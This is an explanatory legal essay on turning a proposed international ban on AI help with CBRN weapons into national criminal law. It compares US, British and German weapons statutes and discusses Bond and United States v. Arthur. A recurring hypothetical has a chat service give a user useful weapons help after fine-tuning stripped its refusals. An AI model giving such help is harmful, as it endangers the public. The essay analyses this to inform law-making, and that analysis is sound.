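# Writing a national law against AI assistance with weapons

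## From an international ban to a national offence

Under an international ban on AI assistance with weapons, states would agree that AI systems must not help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount major cyberattacks. Scientists, campaigners and the head of at least one leading AI company have proposed versions of such a ban.

Agreements like this bind governments, but they do not by themselves bind the company that trains a model, the firm that modifies it or the person who types questions into it. For that, each state needs implementing legislation, which is national law that makes an international obligation binding on people and companies within the state. A criminal statute needs more detail than a treaty, which can state its prohibition in a sentence. The statute has to specify who commits the offence, by what act and in what state of mind,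 and what the punishment is. Most of the difficulty with AI arises in specifying these elements.

### Why a treaty needs a statute

In some countries, including Britain, a treaty has no effect in the courts until the legislature passes an act. Other constitutions give treaties direct force, but prosecutors there will usually still need a domestic statute, because people are entitled to know in advance what the crime is and how heavy the sentence can be, and treaties seldom set a prison term. Three existing weapons instruments address this gap by requiring states to legislate.

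The oldest of these treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. According to *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Article IV requires each member state to do whatever is necessary to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. The duty covers the state's own territory and anything "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The necessary measures depend, according to the guide, on each state's circumstances and legal system, so the drafting is left open. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises Article III, which contains the promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to make such weapons.

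A duty to "prohibit and prevent" requires more than a criminal statute. Prevention also takes licences, inspections and people to carry them out. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief No. 4* records the European Union's view that Article IV is an obligation of result as well as of conduct. On that reading, a state that passed a good law but failed to stop a weapons programme would be in breach. The same wording in a ban on AI assistance would set a very demanding standard, because no government can recall a model once copies of it are on thousands of private computers.

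Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific about the kind of law. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Information About the Convention*, describes a duty to enact implementing legislation and to criminalise the treaty's prohibitions in national penal law. States must also report their measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. A paper from the OPCW describes the duty a little more loosely. The penal legislation must apply to "natural or legal persons", meaning people and companies, but its sanctions may be criminal or administrative. At its simplest, implementing legislation applies the state's promise to persons. The same paper reproduces a model clause that does this by opening with "No person shall" and then copying the treaty's list of forbidden activities almost word for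 word.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* goes further than either treaty in one respect, because it applies to states that never joined them. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member. Paragraph 2 requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against any non-State actor who makes, acquires, possesses, develops, transports, transfers or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, and anyone who would "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects the resolution to affect mainly non-state actors, provided that states carry out their obligations. The method is weakest on that last point, because each legislature writes its own law. A committee of the Council monitors progress, but if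 a state passes no law, its residents face no national ban.

Helping someone to build a biological weapon should therefore already be a crime nearly everywhere, whether the help comes by post or through a chatbot. It is much less clear whether a company "assists" anyone when it builds a general-purpose system that later helps a stranger. Paragraph 2 does not mention radiological weapons, and none of the three instruments deals with cyberattacks, so a drafter would have no existing duty to copy for those parts of a ban.

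### Where a ban on AI assistance stands

As of early December 2026 there appears to be no binding international ban on AI assistance with weapons. The best evidence is that supporters were still calling for one in the autumn. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September, its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as "prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons" (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). He also proposed common standards for testing models, and systems of evaluation and verification so that states could check one another's commitments. *UN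 Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI at the same meeting.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed on far less. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described them that day as still divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails. Three days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue between them on AI risks and benefits, with a communication channel for AI-related incidents. On 19 November, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relayed the interview,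 reported that when asked what "minimum" meant, Trump said "we didn't get into the definition". Almost anybody would count a ban on AI help with biological weapons as a minimum, but the reported terms do not include one. Campaigners for AI "red lines", limits that no system may cross, had urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, which looks unlikely with less than a month left.

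The proposals also differ in wording, which would matter a good deal to anyone turning them into law. Amodei's formula, at least in Xinhua's paraphrase, concerns how people use AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) put the limit on the system, and listed "enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction" among the things an AI system must not do. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". That is a rule about uplift, meaning how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. To apply it, a court would need a baseline, meaning an assumption about the resources the person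 had anyway. The statement's line on cyberattacks instead covers any system that can carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously, whether or not it has ever done so.

The grammatical subject in the last two documents is an AI system, and no court can imprison an AI system or collect a fine from it. The chemical weapons model law could begin with "No person shall" and continue in the treaty's own words. A drafter working from an AI red line has to decide first which person the offence would apply to.

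### Three companies and a user

Suppose company A trains a large model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. Company B fine-tunes the model, changing its behaviour through further training. Company C offers B's version to the public as a chat service. A user signs up, reveals in a conversation a plan to make a prohibited weapon, and gets useful help.

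A is usually called the developer, B the fine-tuner and C the deployer. In this example, all three are ordinary businesses, none of them wanted this to happen, and nobody at C read the conversation while it was going on. The companies may well be in three different countries, and a strict law in C's country does nothing about A. That is one reason to want an international agreement.

In any state that has done what Resolution 1540 requires, a user who sets out to make such a weapon is already breaking the law, with or without AI. A new statute would still have to settle the legal position of A, B and C.

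### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a crime into an act, the circumstances in which it happens, sometimes a result, and a mental element, which is the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. They then consider any defences. For company C, the act might be providing help through a chat service, and the circumstance might be that the user was planning to make a prohibited weapon. The result, if the statute requires one, might be a finished weapon or an injury.

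Many crimes are conduct offences, which are complete when someone does the described act, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even if the driver gets home without hitting anything. There is an obvious case for treating help with weapons of mass destruction the same way, since a law that applied only once a weapon existed would come too late to be of much use. However, a conduct offence can also cover help that made no difference, such as a fact the user could have found in any library. A careful definition of the act can exclude some of this help.

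The law needs defences because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher may ask C's service questions that look much like the user's. A safety tester at A may deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of the model. The statute can exclude such people from the offence, or it can give them a defence to raise once charged. Relying on a defence is harder on them, because prosecutors normally have to prove every part of the offence, while the accused has to produce at least some evidence for a defence and sometimes has to prove it.

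The mental element can also differ from one part of the offence to another. C meant to offer a chat service. It did not know about this user's plan, and it may or may not have been aware of a serious risk that someone would eventually use the service in this way. Nobody can say whether C acted intentionally until the statute specifies which part of the offence the question is about.

### From intent to strict liability

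The less demanding the mental element a statute requires, the more people it covers. For example, a locksmith who copies a key for a burglar could be guilty under a statute that requires only knowledge of the planned burglary, but not under one that requires intent to help commit it.

1. Intent: the locksmith copies the key in order to get the burglar into the house, perhaps for a share of the takings.
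2. Knowledge: the locksmith has no interest in the burglary and only wants to be paid for the key, but the customer has explained exactly what it is for.
3. Recklessness is being aware of a serious risk and taking it without justification. The customer cannot say whose house it is, the locksmith suspects a break-in, and copies the key anyway.
4. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not aware of the risk. Any competent locksmith would have asked for proof of address. This one never thought of it.
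5. Strict liability is liability for an act or result without proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. The law forbids copying a registered key without the owner's permission, the customer produces a flawless forgery of that permission, and the locksmith is guilty all the same.

Intent and knowledge are both hard to apply to Company C. On the facts assumed, it had no intent. Knowledge looks more promising, since the user revealed the plan, but the plan went to a piece of software and then into a log that no employee had opened. A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and the older rules on this were made with directors and employees in mind. A drafter who wants knowledge as the standard should probably state in the text whether a company counts as knowing what is in its logs, rather than leave the question to the first trial.

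Under a recklessness standard, a prosecutor could use C's own testing as evidence if C's staff had seen the system give this sort of help before launch and launched it anyway. But recklessness depends on awareness, so a company that runs no tests may be safer in court than one that tests thoroughly and records what it finds. A negligence standard removes that advantage, because failing to test can itself be negligent. Strict liability removes it too, and the prosecutor no longer has to show what a reasonable AI company would do, which is hard to establish in a young industry. But strict liability would also punish a company that had taken every precaution known at the time, and many lawyers consider that unfair when the penalty is prison.

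### Crime, regulation and civil liability

How much fault to require depends partly on the type of law. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to meet the highest standard of proof, and can ask for prison. Under a regulatory duty, C might have to test its service, keep records and report serious incidents to an agency, which could fine it for failing to do so even if no user had ever asked about a weapon. Fault standards tend to be lower for regulatory duties, and strict liability is common. In a civil case, the victim sues for compensation and normally has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, on a standard of roughly "more likely than not".

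Civil liability alone is the weakest of these ways to carry out a ban. Nobody can claim compensation until somebody has been hurt, and the losses from an attack with a weapon of mass destruction could exceed everything A, B and C own. The threat of a claim may still make companies and their insurers more careful, but liability alone seems unlikely to satisfy a treaty that obliges states to prevent violations.

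States have more freedom to choose between criminal and regulatory law. The OPCW paper accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions for chemical weapons, and Chatham House's summary of Resolution 1540 mentions "appropriate criminal or civil penalties" for breaches of export controls. A state could use both in one act, imprisoning people who knowingly help and fining companies that skip required tests.

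### Four drafting choices

The statute first has to define assistance. It might cover any help, or only material assistance, meaning help large enough to count in law. If it covers only material assistance, it has to say how large the help must be in words that a court can apply. It also has to say whether publishing a model can be assistance, because A only made available the model that C, two companies later, used to answer the user's questions.

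Drafters must next decide what level of fault the offence requires, which can differ between people and companies. A state could require proof that a person helped knowingly, but only that a company was negligent.

The statute also has to say who is responsible for the help. C is the closest to the user and the only company that could have ended the conversation. But if B's fine-tuning removed the model's habit of refusing such requests, C may not have known, and A will point out that the model it released did refuse. A statute that names only the developer leaves B unrestricted, but if it names all three companies, each has some reason to assume that another is checking.

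The last choice is whether the law is triggered by what a model can do or by what someone did. Under a capability trigger, A's duties begin when its model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, and A can be in breach on the day it publishes the weights, before B, C or the user has done anything. Under a conduct trigger, the law does not apply until the user gets help, by which time the weights have been public for months.

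Legislators cannot sensibly make these choices one at a time. Strict liability for developers, combined with a definition of assistance broad enough to cover publication, comes close to a ban on releasing the weights of capable models. A law that requires intent and uses a conduct trigger would, on these facts, catch only the user, whose conduct was already a crime.

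## Chemical and biological weapons statutes: how states turned "assist" into a crime

The United States, Britain and Germany made the same promises under the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but each wrote them into criminal law differently. The legislators were thinking about laboratories, factories and shipments, but a drafter working on AI would probably still start from one of these laws. The choice matters because, if the German wording were applied to AI, a company's managers could go to prison for gross carelessness, while the American wording would require proof that they knew what they were helping with.

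### The treaty wording

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same three verbs.

This clause works well enough as a promise between governments, which can argue about doubtful cases through diplomats, but it lacks several things a criminal offence needs. "In any way" sets no minimum, so lending a pencil to a weapons designer would count. The clause has no mental element, and "encourage" could cover a person who offers only approval. Each legislature had to decide how much of the wording to keep.

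### Purpose instead of a list

A statute that punishes help with a weapon also has to define the weapon. A list of substances can miss newly made chemicals, and many of the substances that belong on it have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention therefore define weapons by their purpose, an approach specialists call the general-purpose criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical except where someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993* reproduces, covers biological agents and toxins if their type and quantity are not justified by disease prevention, protection or another peaceful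 purpose.

The same drum of chemicals can thus be lawful in a factory and a chemical weapon in a terrorist's garage. The reference to quantity gives a court evidence beyond the owner's word. If someone claims to be doing research but holds a hundred times what the research needs, the excess casts doubt on the claim.

Britain followed this method closely. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* defines chemical weapons broadly, then excludes anything meant only for peaceful purposes, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement or legitimate military purposes. Germany kept a list, annexed to its *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (War Weapons Control Act), but left out whatever serves civil purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research. The German government can update the list by order as science advances, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states.

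The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* applies to agents held "for use as a weapon". The original act excluded peaceful purposes from that phrase. In 2001 Congress redefined the phrase to include every purpose other than a peaceful one, which ruled out the argument that a purpose could be neither peaceful nor weapon-like. The American chemical weapons statute has a similar definition, which caused the problem in *Bond*.

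For AI, the difficulty is deciding whose purpose should count. Under the British chemical weapons act, an object is not a weapon if the person making or transferring it intends it only for permitted uses. A company that releases a general-purpose model for ordinary business reasons would pass that test, whatever its customers did with the model. The test therefore works for users but exempts nearly all of their suppliers.

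Britain dealt with the same problem for suppliers of biological agents in 2001, when Parliament added a transfer offence to the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*. The offence applies if the agent is likely to end up in non-peaceful use, "whether by the transferee or any other person", and the supplier "knows or has reason to believe" this, even if the supplier's own intentions are good. An AI statute that borrowed the general-purpose criterion would need a similar addition to reach companies at all. It would also need a substitute for quantity, since a written answer has none. A court might use the level of practical detail instead, although it would need expert witnesses to judge it.

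### The United States: knowing help

Section 175 of the U.S. Code's criminal title punishes anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to develop, produce, acquire or keep a biological weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The assistance clause does not cover help given to individuals. Someone who helps a lone attacker may still be guilty of conspiracy, which the section also covers, or guilty under the general federal law on accomplices. If Congress copied the clause into an AI statute, the statute would not cover assistance to a lone chatbot user, the case most of the debate is about.

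The chemical weapons statute is wider. Section 229 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited activities*, makes it a crime knowingly "to assist or induce, in any way, any person" to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or threaten to use one. Congress kept "in any way" but dropped "encourage", plausibly because encouragement is often only speech, which the American constitution strongly protects. A separate federal law covers weapons instruction. The sentence can be any term of years, or death or life imprisonment if somebody dies. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and then needs to prove the violation only on a balance of probabilities.

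"Knowingly" most naturally means that the helper knows the help is for a weapon. Knowing only that one is selling glassware would hardly be enough. This reading protects ordinary suppliers, but it also protects a supplier who avoids finding out what the goods are for.

Section 175b, a less prominent American offence, may be a better model for AI. It applies to dangerous biological agents that are subject to a registration scheme, and punishes anyone who transfers one to a person they know, or have "reasonable cause to believe", is not registered. The maximum sentence is five years. The supplier only has to check a register, not work out what the customer plans to do. A legislature could similarly restrict the most dangerous model abilities to registered users and make it a crime for a company to provide them to anyone else. This would be practical for a hosted service but not for published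 weights, which people can copy without anyone checking a register.

### Britain: accomplices and "reason to believe"

The main British offences do not contain the word "assist". The Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids using, developing, producing or possessing chemical weapons, taking part in their transfer, and making military preparations to use them. The maximum sentence under both acts is life imprisonment.

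Parliament could leave out the word "assist" because Britain already had a general law of accomplices, which applies to nearly every crime. A person who aids or abets an offence is also guilty of it, but the courts generally require that the person intended to help and knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. So in practice, the basic British rule on helping with these weapons is roughly the same as the one in the American statutes.

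However, a person can be an accomplice only if there is a crime, and a foreigner who makes a chemical weapon abroad usually commits no offence under British law. Section 50 of the UK Parliament's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* closes that gap by applying to anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures, or incites" a foreigner to do something overseas that would breach the weapons laws if a British person did it. The maximum sentence is again life. The section covers help given from inside Britain as well as from abroad, although the UK government's explanatory note describes it as covering British people who are themselves abroad. Many AI services would also give help across borders, with the company in one country and the user in another.

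The same act has a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Under section 47, a person takes part in developing a nuclear weapon by doing anything that "facilitates" another's ability to produce or use one, "knowing or having reason to believe" that the act has or will have that effect. This is already close to the idea of uplift, because the offence is making another person more capable. Any amount of help is enough, and the helper need not actually know its effect. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, the same as for someone who builds the weapon.

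Under Britain's 1974 act, a director or manager is also guilty of a company's offence if it is "attributable to any negligence" on their part. Nobody in England and Wales can start a prosecution under the act's main section without the consent of the Attorney General or, for certain cross-border cases, an order from the customs authorities. The consent requirement matters because it lets Parliament write a very broad offence and rely on a senior official to keep silly cases out of court.

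Ireland chose a standard between knowledge and carelessness. The Irish Statute Book's *Offences — development, etc. of biological weapons* covers a person who transfers an agent while "reckless" about whether someone intends it for a hostile purpose.

### Germany: gross carelessness

Germany went furthest in punishing people who helped unknowingly. The first offence in Section 20 of the *War Weapons Control Act* carries a minimum sentence of two years. It covers anyone who develops, produces, trades in or otherwise handles biological or chemical weapons, or who induces another person to do so or "encourages" it. "Encourages" is an unofficial translation of *fördert*, which is closer to "promotes" or "furthers" and naturally includes practical help. The maximum sentence for intentional offences is fifteen years. German lawyers also use "intent" more broadly than English-speaking lawyers do,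 to include a person who sees that a result is possible and accepts it.

Subsection 3 lowers the level of fault required. Negligence is enough to convict a person who makes or handles the weapons, while a person who induces or promotes the work must be grossly negligent (*leichtfertig*). Both offences carry up to three years in prison or a fine. Section 19 has a parallel rule for nuclear weapons, with a maximum of two years.

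It is sensible to require worse carelessness from helpers than from makers, because helpers often deal in goods and services with ordinary uses. A firm can still promote a weapons programme by accident. Suppose an engineering firm is hired to build a pesticide plant for a foreign customer, who insists on features that no pesticide plant needs and will not explain them. If the firm builds the plant anyway, a prosecutor may never be able to prove that it knew the plant was for weapons. One stated aim of the law was to prevent Germans from taking part in building factories for these weapons.

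On 1 June 1990 the Bundestag, the elected chamber, passed a version of the rule with two limits, as part of a bill that also tightened controls on foreign trade. Grossly careless (*leichtfertig*) promotion would be a crime only if the contribution was "not insignificant", and spreading knowledge in science and research would not count. Three weeks later the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, sent the bill to mediation. In *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Überwachung des Außenwirtschaftsverkehrs* (1990), the Bundesrat argued that the limits would leave gaps, that *leichtfertig* was already narrow enough to protect civilian researchers acting in good faith, and that the science exemption would put certain professions beyond the law without good reason. It also wanted to raise the minimum sentence for the intentional offence from one year to two. As it stood in 2002, the section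 had the two-year minimum and neither limit.

An AI law would raise the same two issues, under the names of material assistance and the research exemption. The Bundesrat's argument is weaker for AI. A court can read the engineering firm's letters to see what the firm ignored about a particular customer. A model developer may have no customer file and know only that a few of its millions of users are dangerous. The word *leichtfertig* does not settle whether releasing a model with only that general knowledge is grossly careless. A legislature that copied section 20 for AI should probably restore the Bundestag's limits or add similar ones.

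Section 20 contains a narrower exception, for acts that are both "suitable and intended" to protect against the effects of the weapons or to let the authorities destroy chemical weapons. A safety tester who tries to get dangerous answers out of a model in order to fix it would have a good claim to the exception. An amateur who did the same at home and told nobody might well intend protection, but could have trouble showing that the exercise was suitable for that purpose.

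The main assistance provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | Words for helping | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code, section 175 (biological) | "assists a foreign state or any organization" | Knowledge | Life |
| U.S. Code, section 229 (chemical) | "assist or induce, in any way, any person" | Knowledge | Any term of years; death or life if someone dies |
| UK 1974 act, section 1(1A) (biological) | Transferring, or arranging a transfer | Knowledge or reason to believe | Life |
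| UK 2001 act, section 47 (nuclear) | "facilitates" | Knowledge or reason to believe | Life |
| UK 2001 act, section 50 (help to foreigners overseas) | "aids, abets, counsels or procures, or incites" | Not stated; presumably as for accomplices | Life |
| *War Weapons Control Act*, section 20(1) | Induces or promotes | Intent | Fifteen years |
| *War Weapons Control Act*, section 20(3) | Induces or promotes | Gross negligence | Three years, or a fine |

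### *Bond v. United States*

The hardest test of the American chemical weapons statute was a case that began with an affair. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer and ordered another online. Over the following months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Both could kill in a high enough dose, but everyone accepted that Bond did not mean to kill Haynes and hoped to give her an uncomfortable rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time except once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

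The local police did nothing. Postal inspectors put up cameras, which filmed Bond taking mail and putting one of the chemicals in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a good case on the words of the statute. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacity or permanent harm to people or animals. It counts as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a peaceful purpose, which revenge is not. Bond replied that "peaceful" ought to mean "not warlike". The federal appeals court rejected this argument, but admitted that the government's reading would turn every "kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" into a potential weapons store.

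The Supreme Court reversed in 2014. Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the division of powers in the American constitution, which leaves ordinary local crime to the states. The Court would not assume that Congress meant to change that without a clear indication, and found none. The Court's published summary adds that an ordinary speaker would not describe what Bond did as involving a chemical weapon. All nine justices agreed that she should win, but according to The New York Times, three of them thought that the statute did cover minor crimes like hers and that Congress had exceeded its powers in passing it.

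Part of this reasoning applies only to federal countries. A British court would have no states' powers to protect, although a similar prosecution under the 1974 act would be unlikely because it would need the Attorney General's consent. The drafting problem, however, can arise in any country. A treaty needs a very wide definition so that no government can evade it by inventing a new chemical, and governments can be trusted not to bring an international complaint over a burnt thumb. Once the same definition is in a criminal code, any prosecutor can try to apply it to an unusual case.

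If a legislature took the American definition and banned AI systems from assisting "in any way", a company whose chatbot told a jealous spouse which cleaning product irritates the skin would, on the wording, have helped someone to get a chemical weapon. A court might well interpret the law more narrowly, as the Supreme Court did, but the company could not count on that when deciding what its service should refuse, and six years passed between Bond's first visits to the house and the Supreme Court's decision to hear her argument about the statute. A better law would write the scale of harm into the offence, for example by limiting it to weapons capable of mass casualties. *Bond* does not prevent a legislature from choosing the wider rule, and the comment *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* points out that Congress could still cover such crimes if it made that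 intention clear.

The opinion also addresses criminal statutes that do not mention a state of mind. If such a statute derives from the common law, American courts presume that it requires a guilty state of mind unless the legislature clearly wanted strict liability. A drafter who copied the treaty's verbs and left out the mental element would therefore leave judges to decide whether the crime requires one.

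### The three approaches applied to companies A and C

In the running example, C's user got help with a prohibited weapon from a model that A published and B fine-tuned. Suppose a legislature rewrote each country's clause to cover help given through an AI system.

The American clauses would probably not cover either company. A knew at most that somebody might misuse its model. C's servers had logged the user's plan, but no employee had read the log, so C may not count as having known about it. If an employee had read the conversation and C had left the account open, a clause modelled on section 229 would apply. A clause modelled on section 175 might still not apply, because a lone user is neither a foreign state nor an organisation. Either clause would give C a reason not to read its logs.

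The British accomplice rules lead to much the same result. C is more likely to be convicted under the "reason to believe" wording from the nuclear offence, since anyone who read the user's messages would have had every reason to believe it. C's lawyers would answer that nobody had read them, and a court would have to decide whether a company has "reason to believe" something just because it possesses the information. If the company was guilty and the new law copied the 1974 act's rule, a careless director could be guilty too.

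A is better placed, because the British test is whether its act "has (or will have)" the forbidden effect. A could believe that published weights might help somebody build a weapon without believing that they will. That distinction is weaker, though, if A's own tests showed that the model had a high level of dangerous ability and a very large number of people were going to download it.

Under the German rule, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at C knew of the plan. If C offered B's model to the public without checking whether it still refused dangerous requests, and had no system for detecting such requests, a charge of gross carelessness looks plausible. The defendants would be individual managers or engineers, because companies in Germany face administrative fines rather than criminal punishment. They would face at most three years in prison, compared with life under the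 British wording.

A's staff could point out that their model refused such requests when they released it. That is a decent defence if they had reason to think the refusals would last, but a poor one if their own tests had found that the model could give serious help with a weapon and that a little fine-tuning would remove the refusals.

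## The US law on teaching bomb-making and the case of United States v. Arthur

Section 842(p)(2) of the US federal criminal code is probably the closest existing model for a law on what a chatbot may tell its users. It creates a separate offence of teaching people how to make or use bombs and weapons of mass destruction, if the teacher has a guilty state of mind about what the lesson is for. Congress passed it in 1999, and prosecutors have seldom used it. In December 2025, a federal appeals court upheld its more controversial half by two votes to one in *United States v. Arthur*.

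### One act, two states of mind

The section has two parts, (A) and (B), which forbid nearly the same act. Both cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the making or use of one. The definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the law already covers much of what an international ban on AI assistance would, though not cyberattacks.

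"Any person" can commit the offence, including a company, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, with a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation. It is a conduct offence, so no explosion is required. The information doesn't have to be secret, accurate or useful. A school lesson on why some chemicals burn faster than others arguably pertains "in part" to making explosives.

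Because the act is so broad, only the mental element separates a criminal from a chemistry teacher. Limb A requires the defendant to intend that somebody use the information for, or in furtherance of, a federal crime of violence. A man who posts a bomb manual hoping a stranger will use it to attack a courthouse commits this offence, even if he never learns who read it. Limb B requires the defendant to give the information to a person while "knowing that such person intends" to use it for a federal crime of violence, whether or not the defendant wants the crime to happen.

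### From the Feinstein amendment to the 1999 law

Efforts to pass the law began after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours, somebody posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching or distributing bomb-making information, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced it in the final bill with an order for the Attorney General to study the problem. A motion to restore the ban failed by 51 votes to 48. Supporters added the ban to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, and negotiators removed it both times.

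As printed by the Congressional Research Service, Feinstein's text applied if a person "intends or knows" that the information will be used for a crime. The Department of Justice (1997) study cites the same page of the congressional record but has "will likely be used". The word "likely" matters a good deal because a publisher with a large enough readership can hardly avoid knowing that somebody will *likely* misuse a bomb manual. With that wording, the law could apply to the publisher even if no particular reader had said anything about planning a crime.

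A quick search of the Library of Congress for the department's study found at least 50 publications substantially about making bombs and similar weapons, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. The department concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them. Its evidence that criminals relied on such material was mostly circumstantial. Investigators had often found manuals in bomb-makers' homes, which shows interest and perhaps use, but one suspect in Kansas admitted copying a bomb from an article in *Reader's Digest*.

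The department still wanted a new law because existing offences, such as conspiracy and aiding a crime, did not cover every case. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech limited what Congress could add. The department believed that the government can rarely punish people for sharing truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if the information is dangerous. The government has much more freedom to punish speech that is part of a criminal transaction, such as telling someone how to carry out a planned attack. The department therefore recommended that the law cover speakers who intend to help a crime and those who know that "a particular recipient" intends to commit one.

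The law of 1999 follows that division. It is narrower than Feinstein's proposal in most respects, although it covers more weapons.

| Text | Speaker's state of mind | Crime in view | Particular recipient needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate proposal, 1995 | Intends or knows that the information will (or "will likely") be used | Any federal offence, or a criminal purpose affecting interstate commerce | No |
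| Limb A, 1999 | Intends that the information be used | Federal crime of violence | No |
| Limb B, 1999 | Knows that the recipient intends to use it | Federal crime of violence | Yes |

The best-known prosecution under limb A shows how hard it can be to prove intent. In August 2003 Rodney Coronado, a radical environmentalist who had served a prison sentence for arson, gave a public talk in San Diego. An audience member asked how he had made the fire-bomb in his own case, and he explained. Prosecutors charged him in 2006 with intending that his listeners use the information. Coronado said he had been describing his past, and in 2007 the jury could not agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day. The charge was plausible because the room was full of sympathetic activists, but limb B would have been no easier to prove, since no listener had told him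 of a plan.

### Three hours with an informant

Christopher Arthur ran Tackleberry Solutions, a North Carolina company that sold manuals and training for people who expected to fight a tyrannical government. One manual warned readers that some of its methods might be highly illegal and told them to check their local laws. The FBI became interested in Arthur in June 2020, after a fatal incident involving a customer in Virginia. Agents searching the customer's home found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described.

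The FBI then sent an informant, known in the court papers as "Buckshot". He watched one of Arthur's videos and asked for a free document. Arthur sent it and mentioned that he had to keep some of his material off the internet. He later invited Buckshot to a paid in-person session. When Buckshot arrived, he said that federal firearms agents had been to his house and would probably come back, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to fortify the house against the agents with explosives and other traps. He showed Buckshot how to make one component and offered to help him build the rest.

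Agents arrested Arthur in January 2022 and found home-made explosive devices and illegal firearms at his house. The jury heard a recording of the session and took two hours to convict him on all nine counts. He was sentenced to 25 years. The teaching count accounted for 20 of them, the maximum the statute allows, although the man he taught was working for the FBI and was never going to attack anyone.

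That last fact creates an odd problem that Arthur did not raise on appeal. Limb B requires "knowing" that the pupil intends a crime. Buckshot had no such intention, and it is hard to see how anyone can know something false. The appeal judges at one point called Buckshot's intent "purported" but said no more about it. The problem would matter for AI because the easiest way for police to investigate a chat service is to sign up and pretend to be a terrorist. A drafter who wants to allow such investigations should write "knowing or believing".

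### The majority's argument

Arthur argued that limb B was void because it would punish too much lawful speech by other people. American lawyers call this an overbreadth challenge. He did not claim that the constitution protected what he had said to Buckshot. To win, he had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses were realistic and far out of proportion to its lawful ones.

In *United States v. Arthur*, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five states from Maryland to South Carolina, held that he had not (Agee, 2025). Judge Agee's majority opinion relied mainly on an old exception for "speech integral to criminal conduct". Extortion and perjury consist largely of words, but they are still crimes. Judge Agee placed limb B in the same group because a person who knowingly teaches a would-be bomber has facilitated the bomber's crime.

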